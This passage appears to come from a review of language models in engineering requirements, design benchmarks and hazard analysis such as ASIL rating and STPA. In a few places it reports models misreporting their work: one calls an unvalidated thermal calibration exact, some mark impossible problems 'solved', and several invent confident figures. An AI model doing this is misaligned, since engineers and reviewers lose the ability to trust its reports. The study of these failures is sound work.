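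| Unit cost of $383 million | Incorrect | Compare it with the price of a tank |
| Ownership cost of $25 million | Incorrect | Compare it with the unit cost |
| 96 hours without resupply | Misaligned | Ask which need it serves |
| Protection from all losses | Misaligned | Look for a figure on finding mines |

If "environmental" referred to the law, the temperature range is also misaligned. The two costs look the worst but are probably the least dangerous, because any reviewer who knows roughly what vehicles cost would reject them. An estimate of $0.9 million would have been just as baseless but much more likely to pass review. A newer model that is more accurate about prices may produce this kind of estimate, so the failure could become harder to notice without becoming rarer.

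The examples establish that these failures occur, but they aren't enough to estimate how common the failures are. The evidence comes from one benchmark about one imaginary vehicle, and the researchers closely read only one of the nine sets of answers. They chose that set because it resembled expert writing, but the scores show that this resemblance has little to do with content. They gave no rate for the second and third failures, and didn't repeat the prompts to see how much the answers varied. The people coding the answers also knew that a model had written them.

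### Designs tested by simulation

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, September 2025) uses simulators instead of human readers to judge model output. Its benchmark, EngDesign, contains 101 design tasks in nine fields, including control systems, robotics, structures and chip design. One task asks for a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank. Infinitely many controllers would do this, so answers can't be graded against a key. Instead, a script extracts the parameters or code from the model's answer, runs a simulation and awards up to 100 points. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, and each task has a reference design that meets them all.

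The researchers gave each of 12 models every task three times. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 34%, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. No model passed any of the five tasks on analog chips. o1 passed all three attempts on only 62% of the tasks it passed at least once. When Guo and colleagues returned the simulation results to the models and asked for a better design, o3 reached a pass rate of almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks after ten rounds.

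They also labelled the errors in three models' failed designs. A failure could have several labels, and the figures below are shares of all labels.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Lacks domain knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Relies too much on prior knowledge | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucinates an equation, parameter or design | 12.4% | 13.2% |
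| Calculates wrongly | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Violated constraints and wrong calculations are incorrect outputs and together make up roughly 40% of the labels. A hallucinated parameter becomes misleading if the reader has no simulator to check it with. Overreliance on prior knowledge, in which the model applies a textbook solution without adapting it to the task, comes closest to a misaligned output, but EngDesign can detect it only when the result breaks a stated requirement.

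### What newer models get right

The best models now rarely fail at calculation from complete data. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 13 models, without tools, on 52 standard mechanics problems, the hardest tenth of a larger set. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved all 52, and seven others solved at least 45. GPT-6 Astra also solved all 25 problems in a harder set, which combines effects that textbooks treat separately, in each of three runs.

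Models have also improved at taking dimensions from a source. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), a benchmark in which models build editable three-dimensional parts, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 22 points higher than Opus 5 at reconstructing a part from an engineering drawing, but only 1.4 points higher at creating a part from a text description. The drawing contains the dimensions, so the larger gain was on the task where the model has to read them correctly.

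Violations of stated constraints have also become less common, at least in the strongest models' final designs. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) contains 16 open-ended design tasks, mostly for chips that guide light. The models could test their designs with a simulator before submitting them. All 16 of GPT-6 Astra's designs and 15 of Opus 5.5's were valid, meaning they ran and obeyed every rule on geometry, wiring and operating limits. But across all 11 combinations of model and software, 70 of 176 designs were invalid.

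Even the valid designs rarely performed well enough. Only two of GPT-6 Astra's 16 valid designs reached at least 95% of every performance target, as did two of Opus 5.5's. The tasks differ from those in EngDesign, so the low pass rates don't mean that models have got worse. The targets may also be hard for people, since the experts' reference designs had to be valid but didn't necessarily meet every target.

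In the same study, Gemini 4 Argon described a thermal calibration as exact, although it had calibrated the heaters in isolation and the simulator modelled 30 heat sources that affect one another. Momeni and colleagues, who used another model to review the records, found inadequate validation in half of the Gemini 4 Argon runs they examined. In a separate run, GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error, calculated the correction and then continued with the uncorrected method.

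Models also have room for improvement on broader tests of engineering work. In *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average over 85 tasks, at about 51%, compared with 43% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also graded parts of the answers, which may have raised its own score.

There is less evidence for drafting requirements, the task that Topcu and colleagues studied. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that generated requirements can look plausible yet be incomplete, hard to verify or poorly aligned with existing constraints. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) warns that unguided prompts often yield requirements that are imprecise or lack verification criteria. These are general warnings rather than measurements. Premature and excessive requirements may well be rarer now than in the Bulldog study, but better arithmetic alone would not make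 them rarer. The 2026 model that Shefa and colleagues used as a checker missed every unnecessary requirement, which gives some reason to doubt that such requirements have become less common.

Small error rates also add up in a long document. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula *p*ⁿ for the probability that all *n* items are correct if each is correct with probability *p*. With 99% accuracy on each item, a document with 52 items, the number of Bulldog prompts, would be free of errors about 59% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but Freeman and colleagues note that one misread constraint can make everything that depends on it wrong.

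### Why models supply invented values

Researchers have proposed three main causes: missing context, values copied from similar documents, and pressure to answer. They have tested the first most directly, though not very rigorously.

The Bulldog prompts contained no budget, fleet size or climate, so no model could have derived the experts' answers from them. Freeman and colleagues, at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, tested the effect of adding such information. They asked GPT-5 to diagnose a fault from a table of raw readings. A typical entry was a valve code followed by the number 100. In a second version, each entry also included a description of the part, its units, its normal range (20–80% for that valve), the value that indicates a fault, and the parts it depends on. A judge preferred the diagnosis from the fuller table in all 100 runs.

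This result is weaker than it sounds, because all 100 runs repeated one prompt and the judge was GPT-5 itself, which may favour longer answers. But a person who reviewed 20 of the runs agreed that the fuller table had helped. In another part of the study, the researchers had the model extract the facts from a planning request and then write the plan from those facts alone. The judge rated the result worse than a direct answer in 41 runs and better in 34. The worse plans often lacked monitoring, documentation or security work that the original request had called for. When the model received the original request alongside the facts, the judge preferred the result in eight of ten runs.

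In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Joseph (2025) gave language models passages from standards and design records and had them check their claims against these passages. Their factual consistency score was 71, compared with 56 when they checked themselves without documents. Of the remaining hallucinations, 12% occurred in answers to queries without clear specifications. This is weak evidence because the models are old and the paper does not break down most of the errors, but it suggests that documents help and that vague questions from engineers remain a problem.

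Missing context explains why the right value is unavailable to a model, but not why the model writes a number instead of a question. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, gave reasoning models mathematical problems with information missing and found that the models failed to request it. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes building such problems by deleting a sentence that contains a number and keeping the shortened problem if another model classifies it as unsolvable. A researcher could apply this method to engineering by deleting the 150 N limit from the tailgate specification and counting how often the draft contains a new limit and how often it contains a question.

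The second proposed cause is copying. Topcu and colleagues suggest that the model finds a phrase in the prompt, looks for similar documents in its training data and takes terms and values from them. A model without a search tool can't literally do this, because it can't consult its training documents while it writes. But training makes common combinations of words and numbers more probable, which could have much the same effect. Some values may also come from the wrong part of the prompt. For instance, the distances in the data link requirement seem to come from a remark about line-of-sight control in the introduction.

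No study appears to have isolated this cause. The EngDesign label for overreliance on prior knowledge records how a failed design looked to the person who read it, but doesn't show where the design came from. A proper test would describe a product for which the usual value is clearly wrong, such as a vehicle for use only in Antarctica, and check whether the usual value still appears in the output.

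The third cause is pressure to answer, which can come from training or from the prompt. Tests that reward correct answers but give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess. The Bulldog prompts also applied pressure by requiring a specific threshold and objective, and Topcu and colleagues didn't test a version that allowed the model to reply that it had no basis for a figure.

Yang and Wang come closest to testing this. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The beam's left end is calculated to lift by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

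In the first round, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of these 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still gave the status as "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would learn of the flaw, but a program reading only the status would get a misleading result.

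The researchers then changed the reply form for four Anthropic models. They replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed", which required the model to name the defect and give a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems with the new form, up from 12, and the older Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9. Opus 5 had rejected between 23 and 29 in earlier runs with the original form, and the researchers couldn't explain the drop to 12. But three of the four models solved fewer of the sound problems with the new form.

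The form of the answer therefore affects whether a model objects. Pressure could explain this, but the new form may also have prompted the models to check more carefully, and Yang and Wang didn't design the experiment to separate these explanations. An impossible problem also differs from an incomplete one. A model can detect a contradiction by calculating, but to notice a missing temperature range, it has to recognise that one is needed and that someone else should choose it.

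### Novices make the same mistakes

People also confuse needs with requirements, restrict designs too early and give poor estimates. Topcu and colleagues raise this objection and reply that novices make these mistakes, but that the experts behind the Bulldog documents didn't.

The reply is weaker than it looks because no novices took part in the study, so it can't show whether a junior engineer would have done better on the 52 prompts. The expert text was also a team's finished work, while each of the model's answers was a first draft. For a company, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise write the draft, and the model may be no worse than an unsupervised graduate in a hurry.

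There are still reasons to treat a novice's draft differently from a model's. A novice's draft often has the wrong jargon and obvious gaps, so colleagues know to check it accordingly. The model's cost estimates had the format and vocabulary of an experienced author. A novice can also usually say where a number came from, even if it was an old project or a guess, and the supervisor can then judge it. When an engineer asks a model where −20 °C came from, it can write a convincing justification that had no part in producing the number.

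## Errors in hazard analysis and risk classification

When a language model fills in a hazard table, its output is a judgement of how dangerous a fault would be. A reviewer can easily check that the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability give the stated ASIL. But the ratings themselves cannot be looked up in a specification, so a reviewer who doubts one has to consider the road, the speeds and the people involved and make the judgement again. A wrong rating is therefore usually a misleading output, because nothing else in the document contradicts it and colleagues who read it will believe that the fault needs more or less protection than it does.

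### Three thousand cases of unwanted torque

SAFARI, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues on unrequested drive torque, is the most thorough test of this judgement so far. Certified functional safety engineers produced its 3,000 cases in workshops for industrial vehicle projects. The malfunction is always the same and only the driving situation changes, so a model has to judge how dangerous the torque is in each situation, not just recognise that it is dangerous. The situations include a foggy car park and following a slower car on a highway.

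Two engineers then reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the labels, and a senior engineer settled the rest. This agreement rate gives a rough idea of how well a good model could do, but it covers all the labels together, and agreement on controllability alone may have been lower. The reviewers also appear to have started from the workshop's labels, and accepting a rating is easier than arriving at the same one unprompted.

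Some disagreement about severity ratings is legitimate. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The correct severity rating is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of a person with dementia who may not understand a warning. The benchmark specifies the scene in detail to address this problem, but experienced engineers can still judge the same scene differently.

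Wu and colleagues set aside 1,000 cases to test nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but no Claude model. With each test case, the model received three solved cases from the rest of the collection and a short instruction on the answer format. In a second round, the model received the same examples but had to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), which brought the total to 18 configurations.

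### Why accuracy is not enough

QM, the level for events that need only ordinary quality management, is a common label in the benchmark, so a model can be right quite often by answering QM regardless of the scene. The main measure is therefore macro-F1, which gives rare and common levels equal weight.

For any one level, precision is the share of the model's answers at that level that are right, and recall is the share of the cases truly at that level that the model identifies. The F1 score combines them:

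F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all levels.

Suppose experts rated 100 hazardous events, 70 as QM and 10 each as ASIL A, B and C (the numbers are invented). One model answers QM every time. It is right 70 times, with an F1 of 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.21. A second model rates 40 of the QM events correctly and spreads the other 30 evenly over A, B and C. At each of those three levels, it rates half of the events correctly and the other half as QM. It is right only 55 times, but its F1 is 0.64 for QM and 0.40 for each of the other levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.46. The first model is more accurate, although it would never report a hazard that needs special protection.

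The best macro-F1 scores in the benchmark were low. All of them came from prompts without written reasoning.

| Rating | Best model | Its macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Controllability | GPT-5.5 | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The last column shows the scores of a small program that Wu and colleagues wrote for comparison. It rates severity S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist. Otherwise it uses only the difference in speed: 30 km/h or more gives S3, 15 to 30 gives S2, less than 15 gives S1, and no difference gives S0. The program scored higher on severity than 12 of the 18 configurations, including all nine with written reasoning.

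The program rates controllability as C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and as C0 otherwise. It can never give C1 or C3, yet it beat 13 of the 18 configurations on controllability. It did worse than every configuration on exposure and beat five on the resulting ASIL. The models evidently used some information that the program's rules leave out, but most of them did worse than this short program on the two ratings that depend most on physical judgement.

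The ASIL macro-F1 scores may slightly understate the models' performance. The experts rated no case in the collection as ASIL D, but if a model answers D even once, common scoring software by default includes that level in the average with an F1 of zero. If the researchers used this default, a single answer of D would lower a model's score by a fifth. The results would still be poor without this effect, since GPT-5.5, which had the best ASIL macro-F1, gave the right level in 41.5% of cases.

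### Written reasoning and the drift towards QM

In this test, macro-F1 for severity and controllability fell for all nine models when they wrote out their reasoning before rating hazards. GPT-5.5's controllability score fell from 0.216 to 0.058.

With written reasoning, the models also dismissed more real hazards. They gave QM to 41.0% of the cases that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C, compared with 14.9% without it. For ASIL C cases, the most dangerous in the collection, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

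Accuracy alone can hide a shift towards QM. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the ASIL rose from 0.253 to 0.358, or about 105 more correct answers in the 1,000 test cases, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.208 to 0.187. The model probably moved towards QM, gaining on the numerous QM cases and losing on the rarer cases with an ASIL. This is an inference, because the published rates of false QM pool all nine models. Accuracy also rose while macro-F1 fell for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy could end up with the version that misses more hazards.

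It isn't clear why the reasoning had this effect. A model that describes a scene at length may also generate ways the driver could avoid the hazard by braking or steering, and then classify the hazard as if the driver would do so. But a drift towards QM can't fully explain the effect, because GPT-5.5's accuracy on the ASIL also fell, from 0.415 to 0.214.

Reasoning did help with estimating the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can safely last. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, although GPT-5.5's average error grew. A model can partly calculate this interval from speeds and distances, which may be why working through the steps helps more here than in choosing a category.

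Written reasoning may also make engineers trust a rating more. LASAR, a tool from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, uses a language model to propose severity, exposure and controllability ratings, with reasons and real-world examples, for an engineer to accept or change. Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety*, a page promoting the tool, reports that the detailed reasoning gave engineers who used it more confidence in the quality of the analysis. It gives no figures on whether the ratings improved. Reasons can help an engineer spot a bad assumption, but if models like those in the benchmark wrote them, engineers could become more confident as the ratings got worse.

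Better instructions might solve part of the problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) tested six models on a related rating for industrial machines, the required performance level of ISO 13849, which runs from a to e. An analyst sets the level by judging whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether people could avoid the harm. For example, an electric arc gets level b if it could slightly burn a maintenance worker who is rarely exposed to it but has almost no chance of avoiding the burn.

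When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without stating the standard's rules, accuracy ranged from 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.99 for GPT-5 mini. When the prompt included the rules and didn't ask for reasoning, every model's accuracy was at least 0.92, and every model found all the hazards at level e. But this task was much easier because each description stated the severity, frequency and avoidability outright, so the model only had to look up the level. In a second set of 100 scenarios, an engineer described the same factors indirectly, in phrases such as "limited clearance". Prompts with the rules were still the most reliable overall.

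The engineers who labelled the car cases had been trained on the definitions of each rating and on difficult examples, while the models received three solved cases. Including full definitions in the prompt might have raised the models' scores, and newer models might also do better. But even with the definition of controllability, a model would still have to judge whether a particular driver could stop in time on a particular road.

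### A controllability error worked through

Wu and colleagues report one rating error in detail. A car is slowing down at an urban junction at 40 km/h when the motor starts to push it forward. A pedestrian or cyclist is crossing the lane 33 metres ahead. The experts rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. The model chose the same exposure and severity but rated controllability C3, which gives a sum of 10 and ASIL D, two levels higher.

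The researchers suggest that the model based its controllability rating mainly on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the distance available to avoid it. Severity is already rated separately, so a model that lets it influence controllability counts it twice.

A rough calculation, using invented values for the driver and the fault, shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 11 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 24 metres, well short of the person. If the faulty motor accelerates the car by 2 metres per second squared until the driver reacts, the car needs about 31 metres and only just stops in time. With the same fault and a reaction time of two seconds, the car needs about 40 metres and hits the person. The experts' C1 is plausible because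 a driver who is already slowing down probably has a foot on the brake and will react quickly. Without this detail, C2 or even C3 would be easier to defend.

The same scene could justify a C3 rating in a different vehicle. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that controllability generally rises to C3 for vehicles that drive themselves at automation level 3 or higher, because the person on board may be unable to take control. The model's answer would then fit a robotaxi but not the car in question. When a rating doesn't specify who is supposed to be driving, engineers will struggle to check it and could easily reuse it in the wrong project.

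### The consequences of overrating and underrating

If an event that should be rated ASIL B is rated ASIL D, engineers have to follow stricter development rules, and they may add redundant parts, analyses and tests that the product doesn't need. This costs money and takes attention from other hazards. It can also make the product less safe. For example, designers might respond to the D rating by adding a monitor that cuts the motor whenever the readings from two pedal sensors differ slightly. A brief, harmless change in one sensor's signal could then leave the car without power in a junction.

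Underrating a hazard is usually worse than overrating it because it removes protection that people need. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) explains that ISO 26262 requires a safety goal for every hazardous event with an ASIL. If a model rates an ASIL C event as QM, engineers no longer have to set a safety goal for it. They may then write no requirement for a monitor, so nobody tests for one, and the finished car can pass every planned test without it. Managers are also more likely to question an ASIL D rating that costs them money than a QM rating that saves some.

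Macro-F1 treats an ASIL B that a model rates as C the same as one it rates as QM. For an engineer deciding whether to use a model, the rate of false QM ratings is more informative than macro-F1.

The effect on a whole project also depends on how many events share a safety goal, because the goal takes the highest level among them. Suppose three ASIL C events share a goal and a model wrongly rates 39.2% of such events QM. If the errors are independent, the model will rate all three QM about 6% of the time. At the lower error rate of 10.8%, this happens about 0.1% of the time. The true figures are probably higher, because the three events may well share features that lead the model to the same mistake.

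Overrating a single event raises the level for the whole goal if the mistaken level exceeds the highest correct one. If 50 events share a goal and each has a 2% chance of being rated too high (an invented rate), the chance of at least one such error is about 64%. Long hazard tables therefore tend to produce levels that are too high, while a goal that depends on one rare but dangerous scene is the most likely to end up too low. A reviewer with little time would do well to start with the highest-rated event for each goal, then look at QM events that no goal covers.

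### How good are the hazard descriptions?

Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible hazard descriptions but classify the risk poorly. The ratings are much stronger evidence of poor classification than the descriptions are of plausibility.

Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each description with the experts' text and scored it on scales from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1. Most published scores for naming the persons at risk were above 0.9. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.626 on the physical consequences of the hazard. But the best score any model got for explaining how the malfunction leads to the accident in that particular scene (the causal chain) was 0.200. If the conversion was linear, this is an average of 1.8 on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4-mini's average over the three measures was as high as about 0.6 only because listing the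 people at risk is easy.

The judge could have been too harsh. On 180 outputs, its scores for the causal chain correlated with those of certified engineers at 0.81 to 0.89. The judge and the engineers therefore largely agreed on which descriptions were better, but correlation alone doesn't show that they were equally strict.

The expert descriptions may also contain facts that the models never received. In the published example of omitted context, a car travels at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a car travelling at 20 km/h. The experts wrote that the faulty car was going downhill. The model wrote that it was on a straight road, and the researchers fault it for leaving out important features of the road. But the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope. The complete case has a field for road layout, so the printed version may be a summary. The criticism is fair if that field mentioned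 the slope, but otherwise a model could only have included it by guessing.

Some of the model's mistakes don't depend on the slope. It left out the 33-metre distance given in the scenario and added that the road was straight, which was not in the scenario. Still, missing information would help explain why models of different sizes from different companies had such similar scores for the causal chain (0.200 for GPT-5.5 and 0.185 for Qwen3.5-122B). To settle this, engineers who had not attended the original workshops could write descriptions from the same fields, and the same judge could score them.

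The benchmark also scores how well the model's safety goal preserves the intended safety objective, and of its scores this one comes closest to measuring alignment with design intent. The scores range from 0.223 to 0.557 and rise and fall almost exactly with ASIL accuracy. A likely reason is that QM events need no safety goal, so a model that rates a QM event too highly adds a goal the experts didn't write, and a model that wrongly chooses QM omits one they did. If so, the score mostly repeats the ASIL result and is of little use for judging whether the goals a model does write would protect people.

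### Finding hazards that experts missed

The benchmark supplies the malfunction and the hazard, so it doesn't test whether a model would identify them on its own. Studies of other methods test this more directly, although many used older models and only a few systems.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw the controllers in a system and the commands those controllers send. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Each dangerous case, such as an automatic emergency brake acting too late, is called an unsafe control action.

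Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA on an emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with experts' published analyses. When they only named the system and the method and accepted the answer, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that the experts had missed, but missed some that the experts had found. When engineers went through the method step by step and corrected each answer before asking the next question, the result contained everything in the published analyses and more.

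This is good evidence that a model can add to an expert's list, but not that it is better than an expert. The engineers contributed to the longer list, and a second group of engineers without a model might also have extended the published analyses. The choice of prompt also involved a trade-off. A prompt designed for STPA raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question, but it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a prompt using general techniques, such as giving the model the role of a safety expert.

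Later tests of language models on STPA found similar strengths and weaknesses. Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found in 2024 that an expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when they carried out STPA on their own. The lists of unsafe control actions can also be long, which makes them slow to correct. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), which makes the model consider every type of unsafe control action, produced between 45 and 183 per system.

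In HAZOP, analysts apply guide words to the design intent. Kranz and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2024 to assist with HAZOP for robots that work alongside people. Wu and colleagues count this among the studies that suggest models can save effort, but note that such case studies don't allow a broad comparison of models. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that when models worked alone, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote were semantically valid, and the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. A warning to keep children away from a powered tailgate, for example, is a procedural safeguard and depends on someone reading it, whereas a tailgate that reverses on contact protects children even if nobody has read the warning.

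Abbaspour and colleagues compared two groups of four engineers carrying out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) on an automatic emergency brake, one with a generative AI tool and one without. They report that the group with the tool took 20 hours instead of 100 and identified 20% more hazards, though their table gives coverage of 100% and 80%, which would be 25% more. They didn't check whether the severity, exposure and controllability ratings were right, so the study shows at most that the tool helped engineers list more hazards in less time.

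One of the resulting safety goals requires the brake system to warn the driver at least two seconds before it brakes, and the table assigns this goal ASIL D, the highest integrity level. At 40 km/h, the car travels about 22 metres in two seconds. If a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead, a car that meets the goal will hit the child before it starts to brake. The goal repeats one of the product requirements that the researchers gave the model, but it is misaligned because it defeats the purpose of an emergency brake. A safety engineer supervised this step and changed goals where necessary, but left this one in the published table. Another requirement in the same list requires braking within 300 milliseconds of predicting an imminent collision. A car can meet both only if it detects the danger more than two seconds ahead.

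### Failure tables and medical devices

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a product could fail and what would happen, then score each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detectability (how likely someone is to notice it in time). Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had language models build FMEA tables from diagrams of automotive systems. Compared with an expert's answers, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and classifying components, and 70% to 90% accurate on the three scores. They couldn't reliably come up with new ways to detect a failure, and badly drawn diagrams made their output much less precise.

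These scores aren't comparable with the ASIL results, although they look far better. FMEA uses different scales, the test covered only a few diagrams, and a score near the expert's may have counted as correct. In both studies, models did best where the answer was in the source and worse where they had to judge a risk. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, a study of consumer products, found something similar for more open tasks. Product safety professionals thought ChatGPT was better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other tasks, but found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish.

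*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 29 dealt with FMEA, 16 with HARA and 10 with STPA, and only a few directly concerned medical devices. In the studies that relied on prompts, models repeatedly missed rare hazards, wrote generic or duplicate entries, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak remedies.

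Hazard analysis may need even more context for a medical device than for a car. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use the example of an infusion pump, which delivers fluids or drugs into a patient's body. The analysis has to cover wrong doses, blocked tubes, misleading alarms, hurried staff and patients who are unusually sensitive to a drug. A flow rate that is 10% too high might do nothing to an adult receiving saline but could seriously harm a newborn receiving a powerful heart drug. A language model given only the failure has no basis for a severity score but can easily produce one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend treating such scores as candidates until a qualified engineer has examined the evidence behind them and recorded the reasons for accepting or changing them.

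## How design intent is lost across documents, models and agents

Once someone has approved a requirement or a hazard rating, colleagues and other models use it as the source for the next artifact. If it departs slightly from the design intent, the next artifact will usually repeat the departure.

### A small departure and its copies

In this invented example, a carmaker wants an automatic emergency brake that keeps the car from hitting people who step into the road. An engineer asks a language model for requirements and gets "When the system detects a pedestrian in the vehicle's lane, it shall apply the brakes." This requirement is clear, testable and close to what the carmaker wants, but it allows the system to wait until a child running out from the pavement is already in the lane, when the car may be too close to stop.

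The engineer then asks the language model for an architecture model based on this requirement. It proposes a detector that outputs one signal, "pedestrian in lane", which is either yes or no. A second unit decides whether to brake, and a third controls the brakes. No signal carries the position or speed of a person beside the lane, because the requirement doesn't specify one.

Next, the engineer asks for tests based on the architecture. In these tests, a dummy stands in the lane at several distances, in daylight, rain and darkness, but never moves out from the kerb. The car passes every test. The owner's manual, which a model drafts from the same documents, says that the car brakes for pedestrians in its lane.

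The fault does not show up in the traceability records, because every test links to a signal and every signal links to the requirement. The faulty link is between the requirement and the need, and no later step used that link.

### When agreement stops being evidence

Documents that agree are good evidence of correctness if people wrote them separately from the same need. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose that 10% of requirements miss the intent (all the numbers here are invented) and that an engineer writes a test from the need, without looking at the requirement. A design passes this test 95% of the time if its requirement is right and 20% of the time if it misses the intent. After a pass, the probability that the requirement misses the intent is

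0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02

The pass reduces the probability from 10% to about 2%. If a model derives the test from the requirement instead, the design passes 95% of the time in both cases, so the probability stays at 10%, even after ten more tests of this kind.

Agreement between derived documents is still evidence against copying errors. If the requirement is 200 milliseconds and the test uses 2,000, comparing them will reveal the difference, but not whether 200 was the right number.

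A derived test may still reflect the original need to some extent. A model trained on a lot of text about emergency brakes might include a child at the kerb in a test without being asked. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests catch faults in this way in programming. They had five models write short Python programs, kept programs with faults that were hard to find, and asked the same models for tests. They counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

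Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone, in a fresh conversation, detected about 25% of the faults. When the conversation already contained the faulty program, the tests detected about 14%. Giving a model both the description and the program raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the program alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't close the gap either. The models seem to have relied on the program once they could see it, so an engineer who pastes both the original need and a generated architecture into a prompt for tests can't assume that the tests will follow the need.

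Line coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, did not reveal the problem. For every model, the tests that followed the faulty programs ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average. Tests from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others did, yet they detected more faults. A model that had seen the program probably recorded its wrong result as the expected one, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected results directly. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) provides similar evidence. Even with inputs known to trigger the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, the corrected tests detected at most about 30% of the faults.

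These were small programming tasks, and most of the models were the cheaper versions of their families. Choosing hard faults also lowered both detection rates, so the gap between 14% and 25% matters more than either rate. The low rate for the fresh conversations suggests they weren't fully independent, since a model can misread the same task twice. Measurements of a complete chain from requirement to architecture to test seem rare.

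### From changed requirements to a new model and tests

*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain at the car parts supplier DENSO. It starts when a customer sends a new version of a long specification. The supplier has to find out what changed, update the architecture and test the result.

Cheng and colleagues first had a single agent summarise a section of the new version, find the related sections in the old one and list the changes. The agent invented content and skipped instructions, and adjusting the prompt to fix one problem tended to cause another. Larger models reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them. Cheng and colleagues write that a single prompt tends to miss many changes in documents of more than 100 pages, but they don't count the missed changes. They instead measured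 whether the model finds the right old sections to compare, which is an earlier step.

DENSO's own specifications are confidential, so the published test compares versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing how carmakers and suppliers develop their products. The revised pipeline divides the work as follows:

1. An ordinary program splits both documents into sections and stores them.
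2. For each new section, a model writes a summary without paraphrasing and names the old sections that match. An ordinary program then fetches their text, so the model has no chance to alter it.
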